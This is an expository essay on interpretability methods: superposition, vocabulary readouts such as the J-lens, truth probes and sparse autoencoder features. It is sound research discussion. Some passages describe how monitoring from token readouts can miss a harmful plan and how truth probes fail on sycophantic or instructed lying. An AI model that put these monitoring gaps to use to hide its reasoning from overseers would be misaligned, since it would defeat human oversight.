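Five directions in a plane interfere strongly, but higher-dimensional spaces can fit many more directions with little interference. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. If a network tolerates inner products between −ε and ε, however, the number of directions that fit can grow exponentially with *d*.

Random directions show why. The inner product of two random unit vectors exceeds ε in size with a probability of at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of *N* vectors has fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so a set with every pair inside the tolerance exists whenever

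$$N \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

With ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, since doubling the dimension squares the number. Reducing the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.09 lowers the guarantee in 8,192 dimensions to about 16 million.

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tried to estimate the tolerance ε for real models from the similarities between their token embeddings. Typical vocabularies have 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, but each embedding vector has only 768 to 8,192 numbers, so the embeddings can't all be perpendicular. Guha set the tolerance at the mean similarity plus two standard deviations, which roughly separates unrelated tokens from related ones such as "cat" and "cats". The models fell into two groups. One group, mostly models with longer vectors, had tolerances below 0.1. The other had tolerances above 0.2 and embeddings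 that were far from perpendicular on average. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

These figures describe token embeddings. Guha applies them to features by hypothesizing that both face the same geometric limits. The study also finds that trained embeddings fit together much more efficiently than the standard formula for random directions predicts. An exponential count therefore estimates the available room, and a model may use only a small part of it.

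### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that a network can't both store a vast number of features and combine them freely, though the geometry can suggest that it could. Composition, as in the code with separate neurons for colours and shapes, competes with superposition for space.

The sixteen patterns of four on-off neurons illustrate the trade-off. Four features that can occur in any combination need all sixteen patterns. If no more than two features are ever active together, there is room for five, because one pattern for "none", five for single features and ten for pairs also add up to sixteen. If no more than one feature is ever active, there is room for fifteen. (This only counts patterns, and reading the features back out may take a nonlinear step.)

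Real codes can mix the two strategies. In one of Thorpe's examples, which Olah discusses, two neurons active together stand for "green" and another two stand for "square". Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still be combined with any shape.

The difference matters for token readings because a list of tokens is a compositional description. "Green, square" is a good description of how a network represents a green square if the network represents colour and shape separately. If it uses the dense code, none of its features corresponds to "green", so the list describes the object but not the code. Knowing that a representation is distributed therefore isn't enough to tell whether a few words can describe it.

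### Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and people often cite such neurons as evidence of superposition in real networks. Other arrangements would produce them too. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The directions are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

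The millions of features that researchers have extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. Guha considers them direct evidence because they far outnumber the model's dimensions. But the researchers used dictionary learning, in which they choose the size of the dictionary in advance, and Barez and colleagues note that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

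The embedding matrix is the strongest evidence for the premise. If each token's identity counts as a feature, a model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions already has more features than dimensions at the embedding layer. But each position receives only one token, which is the easiest case for superposition. It is harder to determine how many features share a vector in the middle layers, and researchers have not settled on a count.

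### When the strongest reading is wrong

The pentagon shows how overlap could mislead someone who reads a vector by its inner products. It consists of five unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. Neighbouring vectors have an inner product of 0.309, and vectors two steps apart have an inner product of −0.809. The table gives the reading for each feature in three cases.

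| What is active | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Features 1 and 3, each at strength 1 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Feature 2 at strength 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

When only feature 1 is active, it has the highest reading. A simple filter that subtracts 0.309 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero removes the interference, leaving only feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is inactive. The same filter then removes features 1 and 3 and leaves only feature 2.

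Sparse decomposition, which looks for a small set of directions that add up to the vector, does no better. Features 1 and 3 lie at equal angles on either side of feature 2, and their sum is 0.618 times feature 2's direction. The search can therefore rebuild the vector perfectly from feature 2 alone, and it will choose that answer because it uses fewer directions. The second and third rows of the table describe the same vector, so no method could tell them apart using the vector alone. Outside knowledge could help. For example, if every feature were known to be either off or at strength 1, a strength of 0.618 would rule out feature 2 as the only active feature.

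This failure is rarer when features are active less often. If each of the five features is active independently in 10% of inputs, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs. If each is active in 1% of inputs, that falls to about 0.1%.

More dimensions also help, because they reduce the interference from each active feature. With *k* active features of strength 1 and random directions in *d* dimensions, the interference on an absent feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For 25 active features, that is about 0.18 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 8,192. But the largest errors rise to the top of a ranked list, and among a million absent features, the highest reading will be roughly five times the typical size, or about 0.9 in the smaller space and 0.3 in the larger one. A feature that is present reads about 1, so the smaller space would produce many mistakes and the larger one few.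 With only five active features, the highest false reading in 768 dimensions falls to about 0.4.

Sparse decomposition also works better in higher dimensions. Compressed sensing shows that a vector with too few dimensions to determine its features in general can often do so when only a few are active. In four or more dimensions, for example, if the feature directions are in general position, each pair of active features produces a vector that no other pair can. The pentagon is therefore an extreme case, but it shows why a high-ranking reading of a large model needs confirmation. How often the ranking is wrong depends on how many features are active, how they overlap and how strong they are.

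### Overlapping tokens are still readable

This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the five directions are labeled with tokens. If probes or a sparse autoencoder had found the directions instead, features 1 and 3 would still look like feature 2. Interference is a problem for every method that reads a vector by its inner products, so it can't by itself show that tokens are the wrong labels.

Token directions overlap because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that, if the superposition hypothesis is right, these vectors, one for each vocabulary entry, are a minority of the model's feature directions. Superposition would then help explain how "spider" and "legs" can be active in the same vector and why a researcher can read both.

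Superposition counts against the strictest form of the criterion, which accepts only one token per vector. A vector with a dozen active features has no single correct token, so choosing the highest-ranked one misdescribes the vector even when that token correctly names one of the features. Allowing several tokens, as a list or a sparse sum, solves this while keeping the mapping to tokens.

*Reflections on Neuralese* similarly argues that the vectors in latent reasoning models, which it calls Neuralese, are useful only if they carry information that would be lost when a model projects them onto the vocabulary and samples a token. Reading them as tokens must therefore miss part of their content. This argument holds against reading a vector as a single token, because one choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while the vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers.

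Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary loses far less information than sampling a token does. A model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions computes 50,000 scores, each the inner product of the vector with one token's direction. As long as 768 of those directions are linearly independent, the complete set of scores determines the vector, apart from details such as its length that normalisation has already removed. Most of the loss occurs when the model samples one token or a researcher keeps only the top ten. The full set of scores retains the rest, but nobody can make sense of 50,000 numbers by reading them. The question is therefore whether a short list of tokens describes the vector well.

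*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that last-layer vectors and token embeddings occupy clearly separate regions of activation space, with different means and variances. This matters for latent reasoning models that feed last-layer vectors back in as input, since their early layers learned to process embeddings. But it is weak evidence that token mapping is too strict for reading the vectors. Models ordinarily convert last-layer vectors into token scores through unembedding, which doesn't require a vector to lie near any token's embedding.

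### Content without a token of its own

The stronger argument that the criterion is too strict is that some content can't be named with a short list of tokens, even if the list is free of interference.

Multi-token concepts are the mildest case. When Claude suspects that a search result contains hidden instructions, the J-lens can show "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries. These entries are useful evidence, but the reader has to connect them, and someone who doesn't know the term might think of a medical injection. Gurnee and colleagues add that some abstract concepts may be spread much more thinly over the vocabulary, even if the model represents each as a single direction.

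Grammatical information is harder to recover from a list of tokens. In one experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", which shows that it used the grammatical information, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout for the passage. Asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and related tokens appeared at three positions. The vocabulary contains "adjective", so the word was missing in the first case because the representation Claude was using didn't align with that token.

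The same mismatch may explain some of the failed swaps, since Gurnee and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the original concept's direction wasn't strongly active before the swap.

Continuous quantities are also hard to map to tokens, because a vocabulary has separate entries while a length or a probability can vary smoothly. When the researchers told Claude to silently count the characters in each line, the readout after a 40-character line included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A reader can reasonably infer a value near 40 from this list, but not whether Claude had an exact count with some noise or only a rough estimate. The strength of a feature is also a quantity, and a token's rank reflects it only relative to other tokens.

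Some features affect the output only through a later step. Barez and colleagues give induction heads as an example of a circuit, a connected set of components that together produce a behaviour. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again. At "Curie", one attention head has recorded that the previous token was "Marie". At the second "Marie", another head attends to the position with that record and makes "Curie" the likely next word.

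The record is about "Marie", but it helps the model write "Curie". In a text about the French queen, the same record would help it write "Antoinette". Its effect, averaged over many texts as in the J-lens, might not favour any particular token. Its role is still easy to explain in a sentence, so it is a clear example of intelligible content that a vocabulary readout could miss.

Concepts that no human language has a word for might seem to be the best evidence that token mapping is too strict. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein shapes, might discover before any scientist understood it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that the concepts language models derive from their training data are so complex that explaining them in terms people already have is becoming less likely to succeed.

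These cases support the claim that some features have no token, but not that people can understand them in another way. If nobody understands the structure, the token-level criterion correctly classifies its representation as uninterpretable for now. The criterion becomes too strict only once someone can explain the structure and the vocabulary still has no token for it. The argument is therefore stronger for grammar, line lengths and induction heads, which people already understand.

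### Replies in defence of token readings

A defender of token readings can accept these examples and still argue that mapping to tokens is sufficient for interpretability. Finding "spider" in a readout would then support an interpretation, while finding nothing would not settle whether the representation is interpretable. High success rates in some settings make this view attractive. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a complete reference solution from latent reasoning vectors for up to 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly. Arithmetic suits a token test because the intermediate results are numbers, and small numbers usually have their own tokens, but these results still show that the method can recover much more than isolated words.

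Even when token mapping is treated as a sufficient condition, it needs support from controls and interventions, because a readable label can rank first when the feature is absent, as in the pentagon example. With that support, a successful token reading is good evidence that the feature is present. A failed reading is weak evidence that the feature is absent, unless the researcher has reason to expect the content to appear as a token.

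This limits the use of token readings for oversight. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens useful for flagging transcripts for review, but don't claim that monitoring it is enough to catch every sophisticated plan. A plan might not appear clearly if its main concept has no single-token name, and a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might not use the token-aligned part of the representation at all. Treating an empty readout as a sign of safety would therefore assume that token mapping is a necessary condition, when it is only a sufficient one.

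Defenders can also point to practical advantages. Vocabulary projection uses parts the model already has, so it needs no extra training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists this among the method's strengths, but also warns that the projection may be less accurate for the outputs of components inside a layer, or when the representation space rotates between layers. The vocabulary is fixed before anyone looks at the vector, so a researcher can't invent a new label to fit it. The researcher can still read too much into the tokens that appear, but others can check the same list.

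The most serious reply is that looser standards admit more false positives. In the pentagon, a test that allows only one direction, at any positive strength, accepts vectors on five lines out from the centre and rejects every other vector in the plane. A test that allows two directions accepts every vector, because each one either lies along one of the five directions or is a positive mixture of the two on either side of it. This second test never misses an interpretable vector, but passing it is not evidence that a vector is interpretable.

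Descriptions in ordinary language are even more flexible. Gurnee and colleagues note that methods that generate free text can express relationships that a token list can't, but they take more compute and carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning plausible statements with no basis in the activation. Describing the "Marie" record as "the previous token was Marie" would improve on a vocabulary readout. To show that the description wasn't just a plausible guess, a researcher would have to change the record and check that the second head no longer found "Curie".

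## When decodable information counts as represented

A probe predicts a property that the researcher chooses in advance, such as whether a sentence is true, so its output need not be a token from the model's vocabulary. The simplest probe-based criterion counts the property as represented if the predictions are accurate enough. This criterion includes content that a token readout can miss, but it also includes information that the network never uses, so researchers and philosophers have added further conditions.

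### Training a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to predict whether a statement is true. Their simplest dataset has sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label of true or false. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 layers, and recorded the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the final full stop, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. At each layer they then fitted

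$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where *h* is the activation vector, μ is the average vector in the training data, *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* until true sentences score high and false ones low. The result is a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction.

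The test uses sentences outside the probe's training set. Poulis and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0. On the sentences about cities, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how such a result measures information. If *Z* is the label, *H*(*Z*) the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the vector, and *L* the probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data, then the mutual information between label and vector satisfies

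$$I(Z; h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

When half the statements are true, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a statement is true. This is only a lower bound, so a probe that fails doesn't show that the information is missing.

### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

An activation vector usually preserves a great deal of the input, and a powerful enough probe can compute things from it that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so if "cat" is assigned "adverb", every "cat" in the data is labelled an adverb.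 ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the label.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results in percent for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
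| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes predict parts of speech almost equally well. But the large MLP can also memorise most of an arbitrary list, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not reliably help.

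Selectivity also ranks ELMo's layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on a version with untrained layers, so the second layer looks barely better than random weights. But the probe's selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what ELMo has computed about the sentence.

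Restricting the probe can also hide real information. In a task that required finding the word each word grammatically depends on, the best MLP probe still scored higher than the simpler alternative (92.8% to 91.0%) after tuning for selectivity. Davies and Khakzar point out that only the final layer has to make classes linearly separable, so earlier layers may well encode properties nonlinearly. No choice of probe is neutral, but *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the choice explicit by defining a family of allowed probes, and any result holds relative to that family.

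Control tasks have a weakness too, because accuracy on them partly reflects the representation. The random labels depend on word identity, which the vectors encode. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

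A control task rules out one particular shortcut, so different experiments need different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position could still predict them. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

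### Information, use and error

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is available. Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a network represents a property, each with its own experiment. The first condition, information, requires a successful probe.

The second condition is that the network uses the information for its task. To test whether a model uses information about truth, a researcher would remove that information from the vector and check whether the model gets worse at judging statements. But nobody knows how the later layers extract truth from the vector, and removing what one probe detects may leave the same information in another form. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The intervention has to make the predictions of every plausible truth probe less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties,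 such as topic or tense, roughly unchanged. Control tasks help decide which probes are plausible, assuming that later layers don't work by memorising words.

Removing the information must also make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about grammatical number moves both to 50%, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was", the intervention has affected the output, but that isn't evidence that the model was using grammatical number.

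The third condition is that the vector could misrepresent the property. This separates representation from information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense, in which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that equating representation with this kind of information would rule out misrepresentation.

The experiment for this condition starts with a mistake by the model, such as rejecting the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The vector may mark the statement as false, or it may mark it as true and later layers may use that information incorrectly. To find out which, the researcher shifts the vector until the truth probes predict "true", again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then accepts the statement, the vector was misrepresenting it. Harding's own example is a model that classifies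 "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it processes "waltzes" as a verb.

Harding includes this condition because a theory of representation should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* rejects the condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce robust success within a particular domain. The experiment is still worth running because it can show where an error comes from.

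In practice, nobody can test every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed. Harding accepts this and treats the conditions as ideals that experiments approximate to different degrees. A common approximation is to train a linear probe, delete the direction it uses, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe can recover the property. Nonlinear probes may still recover it. The deletions can also disturb other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted ones, and some overlap is unavoidable if the network has more features than dimensions. Another way to test whether the network uses the information is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation with values from another run.

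### Belief as a stricter case

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when an internal marker of truth counts as belief-like. They give four requirements that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition, but the accuracy test covers only questions that the model should be able to answer, such as where Paris is, and excludes questions such as whether free will exists. With this restriction, an accurate probe may be tracking popularity or ease of checking instead of truth, because the true statements among settled facts are also the ones that most people in the West believe and that anyone can check online.

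Coherence requires the probe's outputs to be logically consistent. A probe that labels "Paris is in France" true should label "Paris is not in France" false, and it should give the same label to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on sentences joined by "and". A researcher can check all this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, the probe shouldn't confidently label as true both the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and the claim that it has an odd number.

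In earlier work, the same philosophers found that probes' accuracy fell from over 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. But coherence alone is too weak a test, because the statements that are true in a consistent fictional world also fit together, and a probe that tracked them would pass.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on cities would not help us find out what the model believes about medicine.

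Testing whether a model uses information is harder for truth than for grammar. If a researcher edits the vector for "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". But the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing, since a model can use true beliefs to deceive as well as to answer honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a prompt that asks what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and the model then picks the newspaper, the marker influences a decision as well as explicit judgements of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation as a separate criterion, because anything that sorts sentences into true and false can misclassify one.

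### Truth probes on new kinds of sentence

Recent truth probes often pass the accuracy test but fail on coherence or uniformity. Poulis and colleagues applied their nearly perfect probes for sentences about cities to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes classified true sentences as false and false ones as true. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern, because a match makes an ordinary sentence true and a negated one false.

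In the middle layers the same kind of probe handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues explain this by comparing two directions, a general one that separates true from false in every sentence and one that reverses under negation. At layer 7 the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 they were about equal, and in deeper layers the general direction accounted for more. A claim that "the model represents truth" therefore has to specify a layer.

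Probe results also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on Llama-2-7B failed to generalise on all six topics tested, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represented truth consistently in affirmative and negative statements. Larger models may have a more coherent marker of truth. Harder statements are still difficult, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" or a claim about how many cities on a list are in Germany. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appear later in the network for these statements, and that probes generalise much less well when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. But they tested models of at most 9 billion parameters, so the weakness may be smaller in the largest current models.

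Researchers still dispute whether there is one truth direction or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each task and found that most did not transfer to other tasks. It also describes most pairs of probe directions as nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.5. That is a loose threshold for near-orthogonality, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of only a few hundredths or less.

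Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure of similarity between probes. The activations they studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, and a probe's weights on the remaining dimensions change the cosine without affecting the probe's predictions. When they weighted each direction by how much the data vary along it, the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine).

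They also tested uniformity more broadly than most studies, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe for literal truth would rank this second set backwards, giving an AUROC near 0. The near-chance score suggests that under this prompt the probes tracked neither truth nor compliance with the instruction.

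A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues reasonably conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single type of truth fails to find it. But this probe had already seen examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its results don't show whether it would work on a new kind, which is the important question for uniformity. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may still escape even broadly trained detectors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested statements that were increasingly unlike the text in a model's training data, and argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to that text.

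The general direction, which decodes truth across the widest range of statements, also did not help a model answer correctly when added to its activations. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log of the right-to-wrong probability ratio by an average of 0.05, while general directions lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to changing the ratio by about 5% and 7%.

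One possible explanation is that a general direction found by a probe can be a mixture of several specific ones, and only those affect the output. But the questions tested only factual recall, and the general directions also carried information about flattering the user. The experiment also added a direction, whereas Harding's use condition requires removing the information. The result is evidence against the model using the general direction, but it is not conclusive.

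### Properties that nobody labelled

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labeled. A probe for truth, for example, would never reveal that a vector was about spiders. The J-lens returned "spider" without anyone having to suggest it first. Davies and Khakzar draw the same contrast between methods that start from a given concept and methods that discover concepts in the activations.

Once a researcher has recorded a model's activations, each new probe requires no further runs of the model. Researchers can therefore test a very long list of properties, but only those they think to include.

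Another reply is that some probes don't need labels. A 2022 method by Burns and colleagues looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, without using labels for which is true. Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile, because many properties other than truth satisfy the same constraint. Harding expects some properties in a network to be "alien" and suggests looking for them by studying the geometry of the activations or what the inputs that excite a neuron have in common. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions without labels, for the same purpose on a larger scale.

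Many people use probes to answer a specific question. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents its own answer as true doesn't need a list of everything else in the vector. A probe is the right kind of tool for that purpose, though it can't establish whether the vector as a whole is interpretable.

The objection is more serious when an unlabelled property could explain the probe's success. In the sentences about cities, "true" and "the city and country belong together" have identical labels, so no amount of held-out data of the same kind could separate them. The difference appeared only because someone thought to add "not" to the sentences, which reverses their truth without changing whether the city and country belong together.

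## Sparse features tested by written explanations

A sparse autoencoder finds directions, called features, in a model's activations but doesn't label them, so someone has to work out what each feature responds to, write a description and check it. Under the resulting criterion, a representation is interpretable if it splits into a few features, each with a written description that predicts when the feature is active. A description can be a whole sentence, so the criterion can accept content that no single token expresses.

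### From one activation to a few active features

The method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large number, as the superposition hypothesis implies. An encoder estimates the strength of every feature in a large dictionary, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts to rebuild the activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define the two steps as

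$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where *x* is the activation, $f_i$ is the strength of feature *i*, $w_i$ is its encoder direction, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and the *b* terms are learned biases. Training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

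In a toy example, activation space has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and adds a bias of −0.5 to each inner product. The decoder has no bias. For the activation (2, 1), the inner products are 2.2, 0.4 and −2. Adding the bias gives 1.7, −0.1 and −2.5, and the ReLU sets the last two to zero. Only the first feature is active, so the decoder returns 1.7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.36, 1.02).

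The squared error is 0.41, about 8% of the activation's squared length. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.41 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 1.26. Without the encoder biases, the first two features would both be active and would rebuild the vector exactly, but the loss would be slightly higher, at 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.30. With λ = 0.1, the exact reconstruction has the lower loss, 0.26 compared with 0.58. The number of features an activation "contains" therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

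Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features in the larger dictionaries, including about 65% of those in the largest, were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### One feature for many wordings

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, and weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This feature was the most active on average in every example. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text, so no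 single token covers all of these inputs.

A feature for mistakes in code is harder to describe with a short list of tokens than one whose subject a reader could guess from "bridge" and "San Francisco". It responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid arguments, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. A token such as "error" would indicate the topic but not these limits. Templeton and colleagues found the limits by testing examples one at a time, and such tests make a written description more precise.

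They also tested whether Claude uses the feature. When they set it to a high value on correct code, Claude wrote an error message for a mistake that wasn't there. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. These results suggest that the description also fits the feature's effect on Claude's output, but the researchers chose this feature because it looked interesting. Testing typical features requires a method that works on thousands of them.

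### Scoring a description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a method for generating written explanations of sparse features. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 extracts of 32 tokens that activated it, marking the active tokens and listing their strengths. One feature's extracts included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer's description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

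A second model, the scorer, receives the description and new extracts, but not the feature's activations. There are three common tests:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the scorer decides which extracts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, each extract has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the tokens on which the feature is active.

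For detection, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses 20 extracts for each neuron it tests, 10 active and 10 silent. Suppose the scorer reads the description of the "return" feature, picks out 8 of the 10 active extracts and wrongly accepts 1 of the 10 silent ones. It has judged 8 + 9 = 17 extracts correctly, so the score is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5.

A score of 0.85 does not show that the description predicts the feature well in ordinary text, because half of the test extracts are active and almost none are in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues put activating extracts at less than 0.01% of the relevant ones. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a million extracts contain 100 active ones. The scorer in the example would find 80 of them but also accept about 100,000 silent extracts, so fewer than one in a thousand of the extracts it accepted would be active. Ten silent extracts are also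 too few to measure the error rate, because a scorer that wrongly accepts a quarter of all silent text still has about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on them.

The choice of active extracts also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many weaker ones, while descriptions from the whole range could become too broad. They therefore tested 100 active extracts, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 silent ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found much lower scores on randomly chosen fragments than on a mixture that included the strongest examples, though learned features still scored higher than the baselines. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in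 scores. Published scores are therefore comparable only if their pipelines match.

Automated scores agree with human judgement to some extent. People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 extracts, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Descriptions that name the right token but the wrong context tend to score well on fuzzing and less well on detection, so using both methods together catches them.

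### What activates a feature and what it causes

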